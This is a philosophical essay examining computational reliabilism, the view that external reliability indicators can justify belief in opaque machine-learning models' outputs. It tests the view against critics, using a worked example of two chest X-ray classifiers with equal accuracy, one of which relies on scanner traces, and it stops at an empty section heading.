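# Does judging a model's reliability require insight into how the model works?

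## Opaque models, computational reliabilism and reliability indicators

Computational reliabilism is a view in the philosophy of science about when a person may believe a computer model's output. Its defenders hold that the belief is justified if a reliable model produced the output, and that people can find out whether a model is reliable from evidence outside it, without following the computation. They call this evidence reliability indicators. The indicators are how well the model's outputs match independent measurements, how similar models have fared, and what competent people think of the model. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán (2026) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*.

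Scientists and doctors increasingly use models whose workings no human can follow, and some of these models perform very well. Computational reliabilism responds to this practical difficulty. Critics reply that choosing and interpreting reliability indicators already requires some understanding of the model. Whether they are right depends on what the indicators are and what counts as understanding the model.

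### Epistemic opacity

A computation that people cannot follow is usually called epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek start from a 2004 definition by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science. A process is opaque to a person at a time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". These are the elements that bear on whether the result is justified. Durán and Formanek treat them as the steps of an argument whose conclusion is the result.

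This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a moment, so a program can be opaque to the doctor who uses it and clear to the engineer who wrote it. The word "all" also makes the standard strict and leaves out degrees of insight, because a process is still opaque to someone who knows ninety-nine of its hundred relevant steps.

A computational process can be opaque to a person in two ways. She may have no access to some steps, because the machine generates and discards intermediate values faster than anyone can read them. Or she may have access to the steps but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a processor's logic circuits and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world" can justify every step, so the process is not opaque to her. For large computations, Humphreys uses a stronger notion. A process is essentially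 epistemically opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all its relevant elements. Durán and Formanek read "impossible" in an everyday sense, as beyond what humans can do with limited time, space and mental capacity. They accept Humphreys's claim that most processes in computational science are opaque to humans in this way.

Humphreys attributed the opacity of computations to their speed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes a passage in which he imagined slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step, which would make it transparent. This account fits simulations, whose equations scientists write down before the run, but it fits neural networks badly. Someone could check every multiplication in a trained network and still not know why it classified a photograph as "melanoma". Durán's 2026 chapter distinguishes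 two senses of opacity. In one, humans are too limited to know which elements matter to a given output. In the other, the "black box" sense, people can say little about how an algorithm groups its data or which criteria it uses.

Both senses lead to the same sceptical argument. If a person is justified in believing a result only after surveying the process that produced it, and no human can survey that process, then nobody is justified in believing the result.

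### From reliable processes to reliable models

Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by denying that justification requires the survey. They draw on epistemology, the theory of knowledge, where Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates this view, called process reliabilism, with an example. Arthur justifiedly believes two things that together entail a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. Although he has excellent grounds for this belief, it is unjustified because wishful thinking caused it, and wishful thinking often produces false beliefs. If he had inferred it from the other two, it would have been justified.

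Goldman left vague how often a reliable process must get things right. It must do so much more than half the time, but not necessarily always. Reliability can also mean either a frequency, the share of the beliefs a process has produced that are true, or a propensity, the share that would be true, including in other circumstances. Durán prefers propensity, following the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. He adds that the difference doesn't matter for his purposes, which seems too quick. A model's record on one hospital's images is a frequency, but a doctor at another hospital wants to know how often the model would be right there, which is a propensity.

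On Goldman's account, Arthur's reasoning has to be reliable, but he need not know that it is. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is plainly not justified in believing this. The same worry applies to relying on a black-box model that happens to be right.

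Computational reliabilism, in its 2018 form, changes Goldman's principle very little. If S believes p as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief is justified. Here p is some claim about the simulation's results, for example that they are accurate enough for their intended use. Durán and Formanek also put the idea as a comparison of probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy, given that a reliable simulation produced the last ones) > P(next results trustworthy, given that an unreliable one produced the last ones by luck)

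The idea comes from Goldman's remark that a good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

Durán and Formanek then add a requirement that Goldman rejected. If a researcher thinks that a certain verification procedure is reliable, "she would have to adduce reasons for it". Epistemologists call this the JJ-principle: for a method to yield justified belief, the method too must be justified. A researcher who relies on a reliable simulation has a justified belief without surveying anything, but if she calls the simulation reliable, she must give reasons, and the sources of those reasons must be reliable as well. For instance, a simulation of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation starts from random distributions, so its results can't be trusted if the random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek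 admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, conclude that computational reliabilism is a hybrid theory. The belief's justification comes from outside the believer's head, from the reliability of the process, but the person who vouches for the process needs reasons she can give. That reading looks right. A model could plainly be reliable without anyone understanding it, so the dispute is over how much a person must know before she has good reasons to call it reliable.

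### The indicators

Durán and Formanek (2018) list four sources of reasons to believe that a computer simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation checks that the results agree with the real world closely enough for the intended use. A simulation needs both because code without errors can still implement a false theory.

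Robustness analysis is the next source. Scientists build several models that differ in structure, look for a result they all share, and then look for the common structure that generates it. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic. One represented individual Italians and their networks of contacts. The other divided the map into regions, assumed even mixing within each, and moved people between them along transport routes. The simulations gave nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the coarser one infected a share of the population 5 to 10 per cent larger because it assumed even mixing. The timing is therefore the robust result. However, both simulations used the same initial and boundary conditions, so their agreement doesn't test those conditions.

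Robustness analysis of this kind depends more on knowing how the models work than computational reliabilism suggests. In its second step, scientists examine the models to find the structure responsible for the shared result. They can do this when the equations are written out, but with a trained network they would need to know how the network computes.

The remaining sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Engineers simulating a computer network, for example, can compare a ring layout with a star layout and draw on what worked before. Failures also count, and Durán later gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Experts supply a model's assumptions and set the range within which its results are acceptable. A physicist who knows the theory but nothing about the code counts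 as an expert. Durán and Formanek think expertise alone is a rather weak source, since it can be idiosyncratic, but they give it a large role in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

Durán later regrouped these indicators into three types, each with many instances, which he calls tokens. The first type, technical performance, covers how people specify, code, run and maintain an algorithm. It includes accuracy and error rates, data collection, the choice of architecture and tests on unfamiliar cases, as well as verification, validation, robustness and the history of implementations. The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how far the algorithm implements the concepts, theories and laws of its field, and it includes expert knowledge. The third type, the social construction of reliability, is new. It covers acceptance or rejection by scientific and public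 communities through debate, attempts at replication, and checks on whether an output coheres with established science.

Durán's running example is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that arranges biomedical data and published research in a knowledge graph, a web of links between diseases, genes and drugs. Its search method has a good record on such graphs, which counts as technical performance. The graph encodes accepted knowledge of disease and drug action, which counts as scientific practice. The social part is the debate that followed when a team led by Richardson used the system in 2020 to propose baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Another researcher, Favalli, warned that the drug blocks signals that antiviral defences depend on, so patients with weak immune systems might get other infections. Richardson's team largely agreed, research on the drug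 continued, and, according to Durán, further laboratory tests supported the team's proposal.

Durán then imagines BenevolentAI*, a system with no medical theory built in that names a drug from patterns in the data alone. He calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis". Researchers would be justified in believing its proposal only after they had fitted it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. By then, he concedes, the reliability has shifted to the humans who reinterpret the output. A network that learns to sort photographs of skin from labels alone looks much more like BenevolentAI* than BenevolentAI. Computational reliabilism is therefore stricter about accurate black boxes than its short statement suggests.

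Durán uses the microscope to show how such different things can together support trust. People trust it because its makers applied the laws of optics when they designed and calibrated it, because observers bring prior knowledge to what they see, and because a scientific community can judge reported observations. The analogy helps his case in that most users could not derive a lens equation. It is weaker in that some of the people involved do know optics, which is a theory of how the microscope works, while nobody has an equivalent theory for a large trained network.

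According to the published chapter, a person is justified in believing an output, ō, "if and only if ō was generated by a reliable algorithmic system". A reliable system is one whose outputs are, most of the time, true, scientifically valid or representative of the world. The preprint, Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), referred to "a reliable algorithm" and described the outputs simply as true. Its social indicators also lacked the check on coherence with established science. Changing "algorithm" to "system" widens the theory, since the people and practices around the code must now be reliable too. The 2018 principle made reliability only a sufficient condition for justification, but "if and only if" makes it necessary as well.

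Schmidt and Blatt would widen the process further to include the person who reads the output. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice takes the door as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. One of them may therefore be forming beliefs reliably and the other not, even though they see the same output. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, likewise apply the theory to human-AI teams. They count a team's record of making smaller errors on past cases than either the person or the system alone as an indicator of reliability. They attribute reliability to the repeated process of consulting one AI system in one way on one task, never to a single prediction.

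### Justification by transparency

The rival account bases justification on how the algorithm works. Under Durán's definition of transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. LIME, one tool for showing this, fits a simple, readable model around a single prediction. If an algorithm predicts flu, LIME might identify the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For BenevolentAI, the knowledge graph itself can provide the explanation. It links baricitinib to one protein involved in the virus's entry into cells and to others involved in immune signalling, while some rival drugs act only on the first protein.

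Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that this only moves the problem, because the explaining tool is itself an algorithm, and a doctor who looks at its heat map has no better reason to trust the tool than she had to trust the original model. The objection has force against add-on explainers, but it does not favour computational reliabilism, whose own chain of reliable sources has no stated end either. By 2026 Durán presents transparency as the opposing view, but in the 2021 article he and Jongsma list it as a further indicator of reliability and even call it necessary, though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

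Durán's main example of the contrast is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people with convictions or wanted by the police. The network's area under the curve was 0.954, which means that when given one face from each group, it ranked the "criminal" face higher about 95 per cent of the time. (Durán misreads this as 95 per cent of faces sorted correctly.) To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing anyone a criminal because of their face, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, neither of which the network represented. On his theory, the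 system was unreliable despite its high score because the indicators of scientific practice were missing.

Durán's example of Wu and Zhang's network is a good case against trusting accuracy alone, but a weak case against transparency. He treats the accuracy score as something Wu and Zhang found by looking at the network's inner functions, but anyone can compute it from outputs and labels, and accuracy is an external indicator in his own scheme. He grants in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools might have used them to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. In his account, the reason to reject the network comes from what we know about crime.

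### Knowledge of the target, the training and the mechanism

"Understanding the model" can mean several things, and one medical image classifier can show the differences. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that sorts images of skin lesions into melanomas, two other cancers (squamous cell and basal cell carcinomas), ordinary moles and harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses.

Knowledge of the target is knowledge of what the model is about, here skin and its diseases. A dermatologist knows that the size, shape and colour of a mole are relevant to the diagnosis, and she can often check the classifier's output herself, even if she knows nothing about computing.

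Knowing how a model was trained means knowing the data, the objective and the design choices that produced it. The engineer who built the classifier knows that it learned from thousands of labelled images, who labelled them, and that its accuracy was measured on separate images with human labels. She might also know that few of the photographs showed dark skin.

Knowing the mechanism means knowing how the trained model gets from input to output. For one photograph, this might mean knowing that the network classified a mole as melanoma because of its ragged edge and not because of the clinic's lighting. The engineer can know how the model was trained without knowing this. As Durán and Jongsma point out, people who understand the labelling and mathematics of such a system often still have no insight into its internal working.

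Computational reliabilism counts a model's training as external and its mechanism as internal, and only insight into the mechanism is supposed to be unnecessary for judging reliability. Durán's technical indicators include data collection, choice of architecture and the setting of parameters, so a judge may use everything the engineer knows about how the classifier was made.

The dispute is over which of these kinds of knowledge someone needs to judge the indicators. Durán leaves open how relevant each indicator is and how much weight it should get, and critics answer that nobody can settle this without some knowledge of the mechanism. Defenders reply, first, that a model's user can be justified without being able to judge the indicators at all, as Durán and Formanek allow for a researcher who merely relies on a reliable simulation. Others must then do the judging, and Durán's 2025 article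 sets conditions under which those who assess an algorithm should keep or revise their verdict after a serious error. Second, defenders reply that judging the indicators requires knowledge only of the target, so the dermatologist can do it.

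## The objection: choosing and weighing indicators takes knowledge of the model

Critics of computational reliabilism dispute the inference from external evidence to a model's reliability. Ramón Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), a preprint of the chapter that follows Durán's in a 2026 volume, raises three challenges to the view, both as a general theory of justification and as a practical remedy for people who have to rely on opaque systems.

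One challenge concerns warrant, which is what entitles a person to a belief. A good track record entitles a doctor to believe a model's next output only if the record has some property that justifies attributing reliability to the model. Durán writes that indicators either have this property or serve as a means of conferring reliability, but he does not explain the property and declines to discuss how indicators work.

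Another challenge is that people may be unable to see how an opaque system goes wrong. Schmidt and Blatt, who want to refine computational reliabilism rather than replace it, think some basic information about a system's inner workings is still necessary. They quote Alvarado's reason, that such information gives an idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors".

The remaining challenge, and the most important one here, is Alvarado's view that endogenous features, the ones inside an artefact, are indispensable to its reliability. A mercury thermometer, for example, works because mercury expands evenly as it warms. Thousands of correct readings in a heated house are a sign of this, but they don't show that the thermometer will fail at about minus 39 degrees Celsius, when mercury freezes. Someone who knows what is in the tube can predict the failure without taking any cold readings.

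Durán could accept this claim if it means only that a network's weights make it reliable or unreliable, as the mercury does for the thermometer. Nobody denies that. The claim counts against computational reliabilism only if it means that people must know about such features before they can judge reliability. The thermometer example supports this stronger claim for temperatures at which nobody has tested the thermometer. At ordinary temperatures, the record of readings is enough to judge its reliability.

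Other critics come close to the same objection. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new, and that past reliability cannot supply them. Schmidt and Blatt write that external indicators can bypass demands for transparency to some degree, "but not completely". *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, a related criticism, holds that people already implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, and asks about the moral as well as the epistemic justification for using a model. No published work found so far divides the objection into the three parts used below, so what follows is a reconstruction.

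### The argument

1. A person has good reasons to call an opaque model reliable only if the reliability indicators give her those reasons.
2. An indicator gives her a good reason only if it is relevant to this model in this use, and the more relevant it is, the stronger the reason.
3. To judge relevance, she must know which validations bear on the model, which perturbations matter, and to which cases the model applies.
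4. She cannot know these things without knowing how the model gets from input to output.
5. Therefore, she has good reasons to call an opaque model reliable only if she knows how it gets from input to output.

The conclusion contradicts computational reliabilism, so its defenders have to reject a premise. Premise 1 is close to Durán's own position. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán (2023) holds that we have justification once we have identified the appropriate indicators, so somebody must identify them.

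### What Durán concedes

Durán's 2026 chapter also grants most of premises 2 and 3. He writes that no indicator applies equally to all algorithms. How much an indicator contributes depends on the context in which people build and use the algorithm, the values and goals at stake, and the habits of the community that builds it. He expects indicators to conflict, and he offers no complete answer about their "precedence, order, and weight". He thinks the real challenge is identifying the right indicators for a specific case, and he admits that the chapter falls short there because he only wants to lay the groundwork.

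He argues that researchers can't carry a validation technique over from one algorithm to another "without prior critical discussion", and that they must first agree on how suitable it is for the algorithm, the data and the task. A critic will ask what researchers can contribute to that discussion if none of them understands the algorithm.

These admissions do not refute the theory, because a theory of evidence need not specify which evidence matters in a given case. But they do damage it if the judgements that Durán leaves open require the insight he says people can do without.

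One of Durán's own cases shows how a conflict between indicators can depend on facts about the model. Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk. It scored patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate, but physicians distrusted the score. According to an account Durán cites, they assumed the model predicted how patients would fare under the same care, when care in fact differed with a patient's background. Durán concludes that good technical and scientific indicators are not sufficient, even together, and that the judgement of the relevant community must count too. He doesn't explain why the physicians' judgement should outweigh the accuracy score. The reason is that the model had learned to predict risk after the usual treatment, while the physicians wanted to know the risk before treatment.

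### Two classifiers with the same score

To assess premise 4, suppose a group of hospitals tests two models that detect a lung disease in chest X-rays. The test set has 500 images of diseased lungs and 500 of healthy ones. Portable scanners, which staff wheel to the bedside, took 450 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones. Fixed scanners took the rest.

The lung model relies on the appearance of the lungs and labels nine in ten images correctly, whichever scanner took them. The scanner model relies only on traces the scanner leaves in the image, and it labels every portable image diseased and every fixed image healthy.

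| Images | Number | Lung model correct | Scanner model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, portable scanner | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Diseased, fixed scanner | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both models are 90 per cent accurate, and each misses 50 diseased patients and raises 50 false alarms.

Now both models are used at a hospital that has only portable scanners and where 10 per cent of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The scanner model labels all 1,000 diseased, so it is right about 100, or 10 per cent. The lung model finds 90 of the 100 ill patients and clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones, so it is still 90 per cent accurate.

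### Which validations are relevant

Durán says that validation gives a fair sense of how well an algorithm will generalise to new data. In the example, this is true only if someone picks the right validation. Collecting more images from the same hospitals would not help, because each model would get about 9,000 of 10,000 images right. Wu and Zhang's check, retraining on random labels, would not help either. The scanner model would pass it, because the type of scanner cannot predict shuffled labels.

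A more careful tester who reports accuracy separately for each type of scanner still can't tell the two models apart. Both are right about 450 of the 500 portable images and 450 of the 500 fixed ones, which is 90 per cent on each. Their results differ only when the tester splits the images by scanner and disease together. The scanner model then gets none of the 50 healthy portable images right, while the lung model gets 45.

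Comparing the models with each other, in the spirit of robustness analysis, would be misleading. They give the same answer on 820 of the 1,000 images, as expected from two sound models that are each 90 per cent accurate and make their mistakes independently (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). When they agree, they are right 810 times out of 820. A tester could easily take these results for strong confirmation of both models.

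The example also shows where an indicator's weight comes from. A test result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the one than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly:

P(result, given the lung model) / P(result, given the scanner model)

Both models would score about 90 per cent on the whole test, so the ratio for that score is close to 1 and the score does little to distinguish them. Testing a single healthy patient with a portable X-ray is far more informative, because the lung model mislabels such patients one time in ten and the scanner model always does. One wrong answer therefore favours the scanner model by ten to one, and two favour it by a hundred to one if the lung model's errors are independent. One right answer rules the scanner model out. The weight of a test depends on which explanations of the score the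 judge has in mind, and these explanations are claims about how the model works.

The weight a score deserves also depends on how developers produced it. Durán warns that they can manufacture accuracy by choosing the input data and tuning hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers. He cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which performance varied with how different researchers chose these settings. If developers tried hundreds of settings and reported the one that did best on the test images, a judge should discount the score. She can learn this from the developers' records without knowing anything about how the trained network computes its outputs.

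### Which perturbations matter

In a perturbation test, a tester changes the input and checks whether the output responds as it should. The tester has to decide what the right response is, and for X-rays a radiologist can usually say what that is. For example, a slightly brighter image of the same lungs should get the same diagnosis. The tester also has to decide which changes are worth making, and the objection is stronger for this choice.

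Many natural tests would miss the scanner model's fault. If the tester rotates or brightens the images a little, the scanner's traces may well survive, and the scanner model will give the same answers. It may even look more stable than the lung model, because brightening can hide faint signs of disease. To expose the fault, she must replace one scanner's traces with another's and leave the lungs unchanged, which will flip every answer. She has no reason to try this unless she suspects that the model uses the scanner's traces.

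Trying every indicator only partly solves the problem. If the hospitals recorded twenty yes-or-no facts about each image, such as the type of scanner, the sex of the patient or whether the X-ray was taken at night, a computer could tabulate each fact against disease, and the scanner would stand out. But a model can also rely on combinations of facts, and twenty facts combine in 1,048,576 ways, about a thousand for every test image. The tables also leave out anything the hospitals didn't record.

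A cruder test, blanking out the lungs in every image, doesn't require the tester to guess the right feature. The scanner model will still get 900 right, which no model that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs could do. The tester only needs to suspect that the model might be using something other than the lungs, and a radiologist who knows nothing about neural networks could suspect that. The test would work less well for a model that mostly uses the lungs and falls back on the scanner in doubtful cases. That model's accuracy would drop when the lungs are blanked out, and the tester might conclude that nothing was wrong. She also cannot be sure why accuracy dropped, since a network may behave oddly on images unlike its training data.

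### Where the model applies

Durán ties reliability to an appropriate range of cases, which someone has to specify. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses the example of an AI system that is reliable over a substantial local range to argue that reliabilists should not count every possible case.

Durán accepts that algorithms may be only locally reliable, and he gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. The system recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States, although journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán puts such failures down to the peculiarities of how people specify, document and maintain an algorithm in one place. If he is right, a judge needs to know about those peculiarities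 before the system moves, and the American record would not reveal them. (A mismatch with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, of course, since the doctors may have followed different practices.)

He gives this task to experts. The expert knowledge he counts as an indicator includes an account of the algorithm's scope and the conditions under which it is adequate for a particular domain. He also writes that experts contribute to reliability by specifying "relevant internal data-types, structures, relations, operations". So some of the expertise he counts as external evidence is knowledge of the algorithm's internal workings. This is not a problem for a program like BenevolentAI, whose developers built its knowledge graph themselves. But when a network has learned from labelled images, no expert specified the structures that determine where it works.

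Schmidt and Blatt's example of a rescue robot shows what designers can contribute when they do know the limits. The robot maps radiation levels for the police. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead in a contaminated laboratory where the source is not solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, and the current map doesn't show this. An officer has to understand these limits to know when to distrust the map. A long record of accurate maps would not reveal them if the robot had only measured solid sources.

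The scanner model also has a limit, since it works only where doctors use portable scanners mostly for the sick and fixed scanners mostly for the healthy. Nobody would document this limit unless they knew that the model relies on the type of scanner.

However, a statistician can predict some of the change between hospitals without any insight into the model. In the original test, 450 of the lung model's 500 alarms were correct. At the new hospital, only 90 of its 180 alarms are correct, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nine to one and produce more false alarms. She can calculate this from the test results and the local rate of disease. The calculation is correct for the lung model but badly wrong for the scanner model, whose error rates change with the scanner. To rely on the calculation, she needs a reason to believe that the error rates will stay the same, and the test results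 do not provide one.

### What would suggest the right test

Once someone thinks to split the images by scanner and disease, the test takes minutes and needs no access to the network. Premise 4 depends on what would lead someone to think of the split.

An engineer who understood the mechanism well enough to see that the network responds to traces of the scanner would immediately check its results for healthy patients with portable X-rays. But this knowledge is also the hardest to get. Buijsman and Durán, the latter a defender of computational reliabilism, explain in *Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Models in Science* that training sets a network's weights automatically and that there are too many to monitor, so it is very difficult to tell which patterns the network uses. The engineer would also need some medical knowledge, because nothing in the weights shows that a scanner's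 traces are a bad reason for a diagnosis.

Someone who knew the training data could also think of the test. If she sorted the images by scanner and disease, she would see that 90 per cent of the diseased ones came from portable scanners and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from fixed scanners. It would be enough for her to notice that a model could score 90 per cent from the scanner alone, even if she didn't know what the network does with that information.

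Knowledge of lungs would not reveal the problem, because a scanner is not part of a lung. But a radiologist may suspect it because she knows that staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. Defenders who hold that knowledge of the target is enough would have to count this knowledge of hospital routine as knowledge of the target.

The example is therefore a counterexample to premise 4 as it stands, since a person can choose the right validation and the right perturbation without knowing how either model works. The objector can respond by changing the example. Suppose the telltale trace comes from an image-compression setting that differed between wards, and nobody recorded the setting or thought about it. No table would show the correlation, and neither the training records nor the radiologist's experience would suggest it. Blanking out the lungs might still expose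 a model that relied only on the trace. If the model used the trace only in doubtful cases, people would probably have to examine the network, apply an explanation tool, or wait until the model failed somewhere else to find out.

A defender might answer that it doesn't matter where the idea for a test comes from. If a model labels 45 of the 50 healthy portable images correctly, that is good evidence whether the test came from a lucky guess or a study of the weights. This is right about a single test, but a verdict of reliability depends on a whole set of tests, and it is only as good as the reasons for thinking the set includes any tests the model would fail. Someone who chose twenty tests with no idea of what the model might be using has little reason to think so, even if the model passed them all.

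### Three strengths of the objection

People who say that judging a model requires "understanding" it may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for computational reliabilism.

The mechanism version is premise 4 as written, that a judge must know how the trained model gets from input to output. If it were true, computational reliabilism would fail, but the scanner example shows that it is false as a general claim. It may still hold for some models and some faults, such as the unrecorded compression setting, and a critic who defends it should say which ones. The critic should also show that knowledge of the mechanism is available in those cases, because otherwise the right conclusion may be that nobody can judge the model.

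On the training version, a judge must know how people made the model or have an explanation of its behaviour produced after training, but she need not know the full mechanism. Durán reports that Ratti and Graves (2022) count documentation of the developers' motives, the code and the specification among the indicators of reliability. He is sympathetic, but he warns that developers rarely document every line and that even complete documentation doesn't guarantee understanding. Schmidt and Blatt ask for something similar, a "construction model" that lists the crucial design choices, the main parts of the system and how they interact, the problems that developers expect in particular uses, and how they have addressed them. They think that people who certify a system need this model.

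Where it concerns documents, this version is compatible with computational reliabilism, which already treats a model's training as external. But it conflicts with the theory's looser slogans, because the judge now has to know a good deal about the model. Its weakness is that documents contain only what developers noticed. A construction model for the scanner model would help if it included the table of scanners and diseases, but not if the developers had never made that table.

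Explanations produced after training might fill that gap. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends them as legitimate scientific tools even though they only approximate what a model does. Oh distinguishes the real relationship in nature (f), the model's learned approximation to f (h), and a simpler approximation to h that people can read (p). Critics mostly complain that p is unfaithful to h. Oh answers that scientists care more about how p relates to f, and that an imperfect p can still yield hypotheses for them to test. Oh thinks this fits Durán's theory, because scientists can come to trust an explanation method through the same kinds of indicators as any other method.

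Oh's defence doesn't carry over easily to the question of reliability, because it assumes that h approximates f well, which is what someone judging the two classifiers wants to find out. For her, the relation between p and h is the one that matters, since a readable explanation that described lung disease correctly but misdescribed the scanner model would hide the fault. Oh lists several known failures of explanation methods. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used methods such as SHAP, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Other researchers found that many popular methods give unstable explanations, and there is rarely a correct explanation to compare them with. Oh notes, however, that methods designed for a specific task can do much better.

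An explanation tool can nevertheless help a judge who does not trust it. If a heat map of an X-ray highlights the edge of the image instead of the lungs, she can test whether the scanner affects the model's output. The test will confirm the fault independently if the map is right, and she loses only the time spent testing if it is wrong. This use therefore avoids Durán and Jongsma's objection that a doctor has no better reason to trust the explanation tool than the original model. A map that shows nothing suspicious is less helpful, because a faulty tool might produce the same map.

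The weakest version is the hypothesis version, which requires only that a judge have some idea of what the model might be doing. She need not know that the idea is true. The arithmetic of the scanner example supports this version, because a test has weight only if rival hypotheses about the model predict different results. Somebody who blanks out the lungs is already acting on the hypothesis that the model uses something else. The hypothesis version is hard to deny, and a computational reliabilist can accept it and still claim that nobody needs insight into the mechanism.

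It does limit what the indicators can establish. A judge who has ruled out reliance on the scanner has good reason to think that the model doesn't rely on it, but she has no similar reason about the compression setting if she never thought of it. To call the model reliable at the next hospital, she also needs grounds for thinking that she has considered the hypotheses that matter there. The training version and the mechanism version differ on where she could get those grounds.

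## First reply: the user need not be able to judge the indicators

A defender of computational reliabilism can grant the objection's conclusion and still deny that it matters to most people who use opaque models. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen forms a belief about a patient. She need not form any belief about the model's reliability, so she needs no reasons for one. On this view, her belief about the patient is justified if the model is reliable. Philosophers call this reply externalist because it makes justification depend on facts that the believer may know nothing about.

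### Being justified and showing it

Alston's *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* gives the reply its best support. He distinguishes being justified in believing something from being justified in believing that one is justified, and argues that philosophers often demand for the first what only the second requires. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him get out the chain, although it has no concept of evidence. A man can learn local news from a newspaper that he correctly but unthinkingly assumes is reliable. Alston also imagines someone who doesn't know whether his food is made of cardboard. His ignorance doesn't stop the food from nourishing him, since that depends on what the food is made of.

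The same is true of sight and memory. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the examples of seeing a dog outside the window and remembering what one had for breakfast. People had justified beliefs of both kinds long before anyone had a theory of vision or memory. Beddor adds that nobody can establish by reflection alone that sight is reliable, because that depends on what the world is like. In a world full of mirages, sight would be unreliable.

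He accepts that this makes justification partly a matter of luck. Suppose two doctors work in hospitals like the second one in the scanner example. One uses the lung model, which stays accurate there, and the other uses the scanner model, which is usually wrong. Both have read the same favourable test report and believe their model's outputs. On the externalist view, only one of them forms justified beliefs, and neither can tell which.

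Even the lucky doctor can be justified under one description of her habit and unjustified under another. If the process is "believe the lung model", it is right 90 per cent of the time, but if it is "believe the lung model when it raises an alarm", it is right only half the time in that hospital. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of process reliabilism.

Alston's distinction does help with the chain of reliable processes, to which Durán and Formanek could find no end. He considers a sceptic who argues that a belief is justified only if a valid principle covers it, that the believer must therefore be justified in accepting that principle, and so on without end. Alston answers that the principle only has to be valid, and the believer need not be justified in accepting it. Likewise, the random-number generators, test procedures and laboratories behind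 the doctor's model have to be reliable, but she doesn't need an opinion about any of them.

The distinction also limits the reply. The philosopher Keith Lehrer had argued that a person who sees something red must know that the conditions are normal before she can conclude that it is red. Alston replies that it is enough for the conditions to be normal. But he agrees with Lehrer that anyone trying to determine whether her belief was justified does need evidence about the conditions, and someone who certifies a model is in that position.

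It is less clear that a model's user is like someone who simply sees. In discussing the philosopher Bruce Aune, Alston says that he can justifiably accept another person's claim only if he is justified in supposing that the other person is justified. The doctor therefore needs some reason to trust a model's output if it is like another person's claim, but not if it is like the newspaper. A diagnosis on a screen resembles both, and Alston does not say how the two examples fit together.

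In practice most users have some reason to trust the model. BonJour's clairvoyant Norman has no reason to trust his clairvoyance, which is why his belief seems unjustified, but a doctor usually knows that her hospital chose the model and that somebody tested it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of processes with good or bad track records, and call a belief justified if its source is on the approved list. This fits the difference between the two cases well, since the model is on the hospital's approved list and clairvoyance is on nobody's. A doctor can rely on such a list without knowing how anyone compiled it, but the people who compiled it had to decide which track records to trust.

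### Can a community judge for the user?

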